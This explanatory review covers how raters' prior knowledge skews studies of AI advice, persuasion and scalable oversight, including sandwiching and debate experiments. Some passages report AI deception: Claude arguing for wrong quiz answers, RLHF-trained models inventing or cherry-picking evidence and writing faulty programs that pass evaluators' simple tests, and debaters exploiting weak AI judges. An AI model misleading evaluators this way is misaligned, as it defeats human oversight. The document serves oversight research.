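# Controlling for what human raters already know in studies of AI trust and persuasion

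## How prior knowledge distorts a study of AI advice

Experiments on artificial intelligence (AI) advice measure how people respond when an AI system gives them an answer, a recommendation or an argument. The participants, or raters, judge what the AI tells them. Researchers run these experiments to learn whether people trust AI too much, how easily it changes their minds, and whether they could notice when it was wrong.

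The results of a study of AI advice depend heavily on prior knowledge, which is what a rater knows about the specific question before seeing the AI's answer. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will agree with an AI that names Canberra and disagree with one that names Sydney. A researcher who counts agreements and disagreements will record the first response as reliance on the AI and the second as vigilance, although the AI influenced neither.

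### Three kinds of experiment

In a reliance experiment, raters can accept or reject the AI's advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked raters six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. All raters could decline to answer, and some could consult an AI. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI was almost always wrong. In their second study, with no money at stake, raters without the AI got 28% of the questions right, while raters with access to it got 10%. Access also more than doubled raters' confidence.

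A persuasion experiment measures how much a belief changes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, hold a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rate the stance again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic, and the persuasive effect is how much higher the final agreement was in the persuasion group than in the control group. The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger than that of elite competitive debaters.

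In oversight experiments, raters try to work out whether the AI is right. These experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Raters first put a probability on each option. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, knowing only that it was correct most of the time (75%, in fact). After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final probability, and were right on roughly 74% of the questions.

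### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and in an advice experiment it means that the AI's advice changes or determines the rater's answer. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction between accepting vulnerability to another party and acting on that party's advice.

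Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. The one in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has ten statements about the AI's competence, honesty and good intentions, which raters score from 1 to 5. These scores may not match behaviour. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at mathematics but relied on it anyway, because nobody else was available at two in the morning. Prior knowledge can produce the opposite mismatch, because a rater who already knows the answer may think highly of the AI but not need its help.

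Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put the behavioural definition into a formula. The level of reliance is

Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own recommendation),

the probability that someone goes with the AI given that the AI and the person differ. Where the two agree from the start, reliance has no defined value. The formula therefore needs the rater's initial answer, the one recorded before the advice appears, and many experiments never collect it.

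### Knowledge, expertise, belief and familiarity

Prior knowledge is specific to each question, so a rater counts as informed about a question if they could answer it correctly without the AI, other than by luck. For *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) hired five people for each of two tests. On each test, one person working unaided did far better than the other four (84% against 57% on factual questions, and 89% against 49% on reading comprehension) and also beat the AI. The researchers left these two people out of the results because their design, known as sandwiching, assumes that the raters lack something the AI can supply.

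Domain expertise is training or experience in the field a question comes from. It makes prior knowledge of the answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) concerns A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and sees which does better. It cites a survey in which more than 200 practitioners tried to predict the results of eight real tests. Despite their expertise, they averaged 2.3 correct, about what guessing would produce. Recchia and colleagues likewise found that a background in medicine, law or constructed languages did not predict how much probability raters put on the correct answers. This evidence is weak because only 16 of their participants had worked or trained in medicine and 10 in law, and medical training is relevant to only one of the four subjects.

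In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 reliance experiments and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Recruiting novices keeps experts out of a sample, but novices can still know the answers to particular questions, such as the colour of a uniform in a film they remember.

A prior belief is what the rater thinks the answer is, right or wrong. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), raters reported that the AI influenced them less on items where they started with a stronger belief. When the AI is wrong, researchers can't tell a stubborn rater whose belief happens to be true from a knowledgeable one. They can identify raters with firm false beliefs only when the AI is right and those raters reject its advice.

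Familiarity with the test material means having encountered the items or the procedure before. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* excluded from its human comparison group anyone who had studied the published library of test cases, because they would recall results instead of predicting them. Familiarity can matter even when there is no answer to recall. *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* had people complete the same 12 psychology tasks twice, between a few days and a month apart. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially for people who had switched experimental conditions.

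### One hundred raters

Suppose that 100 raters face a question with two possible answers. Forty know the right answer and give it regardless of what the AI recommends. Of the 60 who do not know it, 30 adopt the AI's answer and 30 ignore the AI and guess, half of them correctly. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Raters | No AI | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who know the answer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
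| 30 who do not know and follow the AI | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 who do not know and guess | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| All 100 | 70 | 85 | 55 |

When the AI is right, 85 raters give the same answer as the AI, but only 30 of them follow its advice. Half of those 30 would have guessed correctly without it, so the AI changes the answers of 15 people. Counting all 85 matching answers as reliance would therefore overstate the AI's influence.

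When the AI is wrong, 55 of the 100 raters reject its answer, 40 because they already knew the right one and 15 because they guessed luckily. None of them caught the mistake, although the total makes it look as if a majority did. Among the 60 who did not know the answer, 45 ended up with the wrong one, compared with 30 who would have done so without the AI.

Real data can look much like the invented totals. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz, with two options per question, while a persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. One persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%, compared with 82.4% when Claude argued truthfully and 55.1% when it argued deceptively. These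 scores don't show that 40% of the quiz takers knew the answers. A solo score of 70% could come from 40 people who know and 60 who guess, or from 100 people who are each 70% likely to be right, and the average is the same in both cases.

The same study measured compliance, the share of answers that matched the side the persuader argued for. Compliance was 88.6% when Claude was truthful and 45.7% when it was deceptive. (On a two-option quiz, truthful compliance should equal accuracy, but the paper reports 88.6% for compliance and 82.4% for accuracy. On either figure, most of the agreement would have occurred without Claude.) These results don't show that truth persuades nearly twice as well as falsehood, because the 100 invented raters show almost the same gap, 85% against 45%, even though the AI influences those who don't know the answer equally in both cases.

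Counting agreement is still common. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) includes it among its reliance measures, alongside others that use initial answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports it, but acknowledges that cases without initial disagreement do not clearly show reliance. Across ten datasets, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that such cases are the majority, with people and AI disagreeing only about a third of the time.

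Their figures also show that rejecting wrong AI advice can make raters look more vigilant than they are, because much of this apparent vigilance is a general reluctance to switch answers. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, raters kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. When it disagreed and was right, they took its answer in only 34% of cases and kept their own wrong answer in the other 66%.

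Some measures combine the two errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on judging used vehicles, counts reliance as appropriate when a rater agrees with correct AI advice or overrides wrong advice. The paper acknowledges that in a two-option task with fixed advice, this score equals the rate of correct decisions. If the 100 invented raters received right and wrong advice equally often, they would score 70% for appropriate reliance, the same as their accuracy without the AI. The experiment recruited only people with experience of buying or evaluating used vehicles, so its scores probably reflect a good deal of the raters' own judgement.

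### What random assignment protects

Random assignment keeps prior knowledge from biasing the difference between groups, because chance decides which raters get the AI. In the film experiment, someone with a perfect memory for costumes was as likely to be in one group as in the other. With hundreds of participants, the groups will have similar shares of informed raters, so the fall from 28% to 10% was caused by access to the AI, not by a difference in what the groups already knew.

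Prior knowledge shrinks the measured effect of wrong advice. In a hypothetical group of 100 raters, wrong advice lowers average accuracy by 15 percentage points. The 40 who already know the answer are unaffected, while accuracy among the other 60 falls from 50% to 25%. Both figures are correct, but the 15-point drop is the effect on all raters and the 25-point drop is the effect on those who don't know the answer.

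Prior knowledge also limits how far a score can move. Solo quiz takers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues were right 70.2% of the time, so truthful persuasion could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while deception could lower it by up to 70.2. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when persuading truthfully and lowered it by 15.1 when deceiving. Deception looks stronger in raw points, but truthful persuasion looks stronger as a share of the maximum possible change, at 41% against 22%. Neither comparison shows which works better on a person who does not know the answer.

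Ceiling effects also appear in attitude research. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low and 3.7 among those whose initial agreement was fairly high. They suggest that the second group may have had less room to increase its agreement. The lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. However, knowledge was not randomly assigned, so some other trait of well-informed people could explain this difference.

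Random assignment does not protect comparisons between groups that were not randomised together, such as participants in different studies. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023), writing about behavioural interventions in general, showed that the effect a study observes depends on its mix of participants, including their intelligence and experience. Liu and colleagues faced this problem when they tested a second model, DeepSeek v3, in a follow-up with no human persuaders. They compared the model with the human persuaders from their first study, using only the question types the two studies shared, and called the linguistic part of that comparison exploratory because participants had not been randomised across the studies.

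Comparisons between tasks have the same weakness. Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and unaided people on factual questions and reading comprehension. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on the factual questions, raters who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that raters answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. A person and a model working this way can together outscore either one alone, even if the person never detects an AI error. The evidence is indirect, since harder questions may also prompt longer conversations, and the reading test showed no such pattern. But when Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few raters could answer, people with an AI's help scored 71%, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

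Prior knowledge can distort a comparison most plainly when the groups were not randomly assigned. Alongside their randomised groups, Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who researched the 48 questions without AI. This group scored 73%, level with the people who had GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them. With so few people, the result could be due to who happened to sign up, so it does not show that GPT-4's answers were worthless.

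Researchers use the word "confound" loosely for several of these problems. Strictly, a confounder affects both which group a person ends up in and how that person scores. Marcoccia and colleagues apply the word to the fact that following AI advice is usually sensible, which makes it hard to call deference a lapse of judgement. Randomisation would not remove this problem, because it concerns how to interpret the results. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes people's differing tendencies to trust as a potential confounding factor in studies of programmers. This is right when participants were not randomly assigned to groups. In a randomised study, those tendencies add noise or alter the size of the effect. Prior knowledge also confounds comparisons between groups that were not randomly assigned. Within a randomised experiment, it dilutes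 effects, limits them and makes agreement hard to interpret.

Researchers have three main ways to control for prior knowledge. They can use raters who do not know the answer, record what raters think before showing them the AI's advice, or compare experts with novices. All three are disputed. Dropping informed raters from the data can change what a study estimates, or bias the estimate, depending on when and how the researchers decide who was informed. Asking raters for an answer first may change how they respond to the AI afterwards. Researchers who compare experts with novices often assume that knowing the answer protects people from a misleading AI, but the evidence on that is mixed.

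## The case for using raters who do not know the answer

The most direct way to stop prior knowledge from distorting a study is to use raters who do not know the answers. Such raters also suit research on scalable oversight, because people most need a method for supervising AI when they cannot check its answers themselves. A rater who already knows the answer can mark the AI right or wrong without using the method, so the rating does not show whether the method works.

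Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, made this argument with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3's training data included a vast amount of medical text, and Cotra suspected that the model could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, however, it tended to imitate a random internet user. People who knew less medicine than GPT-3 would struggle to get its best advice or to recognise it. Cotra expected the same difficulty with future systems that outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything, and argued that researchers should practise on models still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

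Uninformed raters also make results easier to interpret. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied debate, a protocol in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. They wanted judges who were uncertain, so that they could credit a correct verdict to the debate rather than to the judge's prior knowledge.

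### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which an AI is better at some task than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group works with the AI and tries to match the judgements of the more capable group. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers first train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then look for a way to get equally good functions out of it. In another, people who are fluent in English but have only a dictionary for French try to match the results that bilingual speakers get from a translation model.

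The less capable group is allowed to use AI helpers that explain technical terms or split a hard question into parts small enough to judge, but it cannot ask the experts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues extended this ban to anything the experts had already written. The experts only score the result at the end. Without them, the researcher would know no better than the raters whether the answers were right.

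As AI improves, people who can outperform it become harder to find. For *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for tests hard enough for current models and found that most benchmarks were either largely solved or unreliably marked. They settled on programming problems and logic puzzles, where a computer can check the answer without a human expert.

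### Ten people, two tests

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment. Participants could chat with the AI but not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. The AI was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns in training.

The ten participants came through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and formed two groups of five. One group answered questions from MMLU, a set of practice-exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of roughly 5,000 words. A story of that length normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. Every question had four options.

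Each person answered 100 questions with the AI's help and then a different 100 without it. Any skill they gained along the way would therefore raise their unaided scores and make the AI look less useful. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, and this taught them which ways of questioning the AI worked. People who supervise an AI on questions that nobody can answer would not get that feedback.

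| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked plainly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People alone, answers pooled by weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| People with the AI, answers pooled by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

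With the AI, people scored 18 points higher on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY than they did alone. They also beat the AI's best solo score by about 10 points on each test. The expert figures are rough guides, because the MMLU figure is a guess at what a panel of specialists would score and the QuALITY figure comes from readers with no time limit.

These averages cover four people per test, because Bowman and colleagues left out the two who had outscored the AI without its help. The researchers could not rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They acknowledged that excluding the two made them less likely to see cases where the AI failed to help. It also means that the averages describe only people who had not outscored the AI on their own.

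The remaining eight still knew a good deal. The MMLU group scored 57% unaided, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, a score of 57% means knowing about 43% of the answers. Sandwiching allows this because it only requires people to do worse than experts. But the assisted score of 75% averages together questions that people could already answer and questions on which they needed the AI.

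### Screening people

Dropping two people because of their scores is a crude form of screening by quiz. A researcher could instead quiz raters beforehand and admit only those who fail, but the questions are hard to choose. If the quiz uses the experiment's own questions, raters see them early and may think about them or look up the answers. If it uses other questions from the same field, it measures domain expertise, which does not reliably predict whether someone knows a particular answer. On a test as varied as MMLU, failing a law question is weak evidence that a rater will fail a chemistry question.

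Screening raters by background is easier but often less strict. Carro and colleagues describe their human judges as non-experts in the science and technology under debate. They recruited the judges through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and required only that they speak English as a first language and have a 95% approval rate for earlier work on the site, so a physicist could have qualified. Even a stricter rule might achieve little, because Recchia and colleagues found no link between relevant background and accuracy, although few of their participants had such a background.

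Some researchers select raters for skill at judging while keeping the answers secret. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had 30 people train as debate judges and chose 21 for the main experiment. They chose judges by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, and deliberately ignored how often they were right. The results therefore describe capable judges who lack the answer, and a random group of uninformed people might do worse.

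A language model can also simulate a novice. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system for people who want a website but cannot write a professional specification for one. The system asks the user simple multiple-choice questions about one part of the site at a time and builds a requirements document from the replies. In most of the tests, the user was the language model DeepSeek-R1, instructed to behave like a non-expert. When GPT-5 wrote the documents, they met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary free-form conversation.

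Zhou and colleagues compared the simulated user with real users and also ran some tests with people. But the simulated user, DeepSeek-R1, was given the complete list of requirements and had a language model's knowledge of software. It acted as a novice only because it was instructed to, so the result depends on how convincingly it did so.

### Choosing questions that people cannot answer

Researchers who cannot be sure what a person knows can use questions that hardly anyone can answer. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments they expected the public to be unfamiliar with, including mirror life, controlled nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. One statement in each pair was true, and the other was a plausible falsehood of similar length and detail. Before the debates, people picked the true statement 48.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

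That average does not show that every judge was ignorant of the answer. Carro and colleagues arranged their sample so that about half the judges held the correct general view of a topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist, and half held the opposite view. A correct general view makes a judge more likely to pick the true statement, and a mistaken one does the reverse. If, of 100 judges, 40 knew the answer, 20 guessed and 40 were firmly wrong, the group would average 50%, the same as if all 100 had guessed.

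Questions that are obscure to people may be easy for a language model, which matters because many debate studies use AI judges as cheap substitutes for human ones. Without special instructions, the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested picked the true statement about 80% of the time before any debate. To study judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers had to prompt the models to hold them.

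Another approach is to use only questions that people have already gotten wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used questions from QuALITY. To make sure the questions were hard but answerable, it kept those that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time.

This filter also lets through some bad questions, because people fail those too. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, to rate each official answer. The debaters called 10% of the answers completely arguable and another 3% wrong or probably wrong. Faulty questions contributed to 13% of the mistaken verdicts in debates between people. A rater who rejects the official answer to such a question may have understood the story correctly.

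### Limiting time

A time limit prevents people from finding an answer they could otherwise work out. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a QuALITY story and a question with two possible answers. The workers rotated through three versions of the task and never saw the same question twice. One version had only the story, another added short extracts that writers had chosen to support each answer, and the third added both the extracts and a written argument for each answer.

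The extracts raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. This may be because the writers worked separately, so neither argument addressed the other's weaknesses. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), tested this by adding a round of counter-arguments. People still performed about equally well with or without the arguments. The exact time limit seems not to have mattered much in the first study, since pilot tests with 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy.

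*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used time limits to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters are too rushed to catch mistakes, the model may learn to produce answers that only sound right.

In the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question. They could see the story, the AI's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the models before and after RLHF. No one saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had answered. Participants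 earned more money for correct decisions.

| Task and source of the training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong AI answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests per program | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

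RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. In one reading condition, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

The models in this experiment were small, with about seven billion parameters each. Carro and colleagues cite a more recent experiment, from 2026, that had a related problem. In that experiment, training AI debaters against a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

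A time limit in an experiment can be realistic, because real supervisors are often short of time. Zhou and colleagues note that people who build software by describing it to an AI may lack the time to check the result, as well as the expertise. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could program, so they resembled busy engineers more than people who cannot read code. An extra hour might solve the problem for a busy engineer, but it would do little for someone who doesn't know the programming language.

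### Hiding the source text

Withholding the text leaves raters with less information than a time limit does. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges received a question about a story and two possible answers, but not the story itself. Debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short extracts that the software had confirmed as genuine. The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

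Before the arguments began, judges in 91% of the debates put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55%. This is stronger evidence of ignorance than an average near 50%, because it shows that individual judges had no firm opinion about the questions they were judging. With human debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, judges reached 84% accuracy, against 74% with a human consultant. With GPT-4 in those roles, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy.

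Judges in such an experiment soon learn about the story, since every extract reveals more of it. In principle, a debate could continue until the judge had read the whole story. Michael and colleagues therefore deducted points for each extra round, and no one judged more than one question about the same story. On average, a human debate revealed 3.5% of the text.

By 2024, AI debaters were good enough to help human judges. In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges who could not see the story were right 88% of the time after a debate between AIs and 78% of the time after consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, which is better than the 50% expected by chance, perhaps because the wording of a question or an answer gives something away. People may therefore still guess better than chance when a text is hidden, even if they feel they have no idea.

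Debate helped judges in these experiments but not in the two from 2022. However, hiding the text was only one of several changes. The later judges could also follow the arguments for longer and had no 90-second time limit, and the debaters were different. The four experiments can't show which of these changes made debate useful.

Fiction suits this kind of experiment because nobody can know the events of an invented story from general knowledge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories, each with a known culprit but with evidence that people could read in more than one way. In each debate, two AIs that had the full story accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. Each of 369 judges read an outline of the case and then one debate, and chose the suspect they thought was guilty.

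The researchers rewrote one side of most debates to include a rhetorical trick, such as padding, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The rewritten side accused the guilty suspect in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The judges did not already know who the culprit was, so the style of the arguments could influence them directly. The figure probably overstates the general effect of such tricks, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges.

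A story that is new to a person may be familiar to a language model. Michael and colleagues warned that their public-domain stories were probably in GPT-4's training data. This did not matter in their study because all the judges were people. Khan and colleagues used AI judges and tested them without the story or any arguments. The AI judges scored 48%, so they showed no sign of remembering the answers.

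### Missing information and missing expertise

A rater who has not read a story can often settle a question about it once shown the right paragraph, but a rater without medical training may not know which side a paragraph from a surgical journal supports. Future AI systems are likely to surpass people in reasoning and skill as well as in access to documents, so success in studies that hide a story from raters may not carry over to those systems.

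Michael and colleagues, who hid the stories from their judges, acknowledged that they had addressed only "a limited notion of expertise gap". Khan and colleagues, who also hid the stories, acknowledged that their results depend on verified quotations. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot, and a judge with no access to the story could not detect it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested how much the benefits of debate depend on hidden information. Their judges were language models, not people, and most were weaker than the debating models. The nine tasks included reading tests with an article hidden from the judges, as well as mathematics, logic and general knowledge questions with nothing hidden.

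When the article was hidden, judges were more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Judges who could read the article did at least as well as those who saw a debate without it. On tasks where nothing was hidden, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues considered consultancy a weak baseline because half of all consultants argue for a wrong answer.

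Elasky and colleagues found that debate can help when nothing is hidden from the judge, but only under certain conditions. They also used AI judges, with more recent models. One AI solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic AI agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker AI judge then read the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct.

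The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three of them, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the AI that wrote the solution. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and judges checked solutions far less often after a critic had commented. Elasky and colleagues treat this rule as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

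If the rule also applies to people, it would explain why hidden-text experiments tend to favour debate. Hiding the story guarantees that the debaters know more than the judge, and verified quotations give the judge an easy way to check their claims. Outside the laboratory, an uninformed person may have neither better-informed debaters nor an easy way to check what they say. But results from AI judges are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while its effects on AI judges ranged from significant improvements to significant declines.

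The human judges improved without a hidden text or verified quotations, which is evidence against the view that debate helps people only when researchers withhold a document. The improvement was modest, however. About half of it brought judges up from below chance to 50%, and their final score was far lower than the 84% and 88% in the hidden-story experiments. Different people, questions and debaters may account for some of that gap. The judges mainly lacked facts, since Carro and colleagues chose questions with unfamiliar content but a simple structure. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about problems that people could not follow even with all the facts.

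The experiment by Bowman and colleagues included raters who lacked time, on QuALITY, and raters who lacked knowledge, on MMLU. The QuALITY participants could ask the AI for a quotation and then search the story for it. The MMLU participants had no source to consult, so they asked the AI the same question in several ways and looked for contradictions. Help from the AI raised average confidence from 38% to 75% on QuALITY and from 54% to 80% on MMLU. The typical gap between how confident people were and how often they were right shrank from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but grew from 6 points to 12 on MMLU.

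## The case for recording what raters think first

If raters answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again, the researcher can see who changed their mind on which questions. Raters who already knew the answer can stay in the data, because their first response shows that they gave it before seeing the advice.

Keeping every participant also makes the sample more realistic, since people who use AI at work usually know something about the job. Bowman and colleagues left out the two participants who scored higher than the AI without its help, who were perhaps best placed to catch its mistakes. A study that records initial answers can report results separately for raters who began right and raters who began wrong, as well as for all raters combined. Answering first may change how people treat the advice, but many researchers accept that risk.

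### Answer, advice, answer

The procedure comes from research on how people take advice from one another. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Sniezek and Buckley introduced it as the "judge-advisor system". The judge is the person who has to decide, which in a study of AI advice is the rater. The advisor is typically a stranger who isn't in the room. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, add that the advice can come from an algorithm and that the advisor doesn't have to argue for it.

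*More Isn't Always Better* used the procedure with 348 raters, who each made 50 predictions on one of three subjects: whether someone in US census data earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Each prediction had four steps:

1. The rater read a short profile of the person.
2. The rater chose one of two answers and gave a confidence rating on a seven-point scale.
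3. The AI's prediction appeared with a brief explanation. The rater had to pick out the facts that the explanation mentioned, as proof of having read it.
4. The rater chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

Some raters saw advice from one AI and others from three or five. Every AI was right about 35 of the 50 cases.

On the income questions, raters with one AI ended up agreeing with it 86% of the time. But when their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer only 54% of the time. A study that didn't record initial answers could have reported only the 86% figure.

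Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 reliance experiments, and in 20 of them raters answered both before and after seeing the advice. Four showed the advice from the start, and two of those used both methods. Asking for an initial answer is probably less common in research on AI advice as a whole, because the review covered only experiments with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require an initial answer.

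### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure the effect of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer).

Suppose a rater guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, sees an AI estimate of 600 km, and revises the guess to 460 km. The rater has moved 60 km of the 200 km toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A rater who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

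Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advice when the description of the advisor suggested poor quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

Bailey and colleagues describe a weight of 0.5 as rational, because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one alone. On that view, most people give advice too little weight. But someone who has just driven between the two cities and read the odometer should give a stranger's guess almost no weight. A low weight may therefore reflect either knowledge or stubbornness, and researchers cannot tell which from the weight alone. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to a combination of confidence in one's first answer and low trust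 in the advice, which is a reason to record confidence along with the answer.

The ratio is also undefined when the advice matches the initial answer, because the denominator is zero. When the two nearly match, small changes produce extreme scores. For example, a rater who starts at 500, receives the advice 502 and finishes at 510 has a weight of 5. A rater who moves away from the advice gets a negative score, and versions of the formula that ignore minus signs count this as taking the advice. The formula in the appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis ignores the signs and is also printed upside down, so a rater who disregarded the advice would have no score.

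The average weight people give to advice can mislead even when each individual score makes sense. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats Soll and Larrick's warning that a mean of 0.3 can look as if everyone moved a little toward the advice, when people may have used different strategies. Seven people who ignore the advice and three who copy it also average 0.3. On a two-option question, a rater can only stay or switch, so the weight is always 0 or 1 when it is defined. Researchers who use such questions usually count right and wrong answers instead.

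### Eight combinations

The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues named four of them in a 2023 paper, and *Knowing About Knowing* uses that paper's measures. The last column of the table applies the scheme to the 100 invented raters from the first section, once with right advice and once with wrong advice. Forty of them know the answer, 30 guess and then follow the AI, and 30 guess and ignore it.

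| Initial answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Name | Invented raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | | 70 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive AI reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Negative self-reliance | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Positive self-reliance | 55 |
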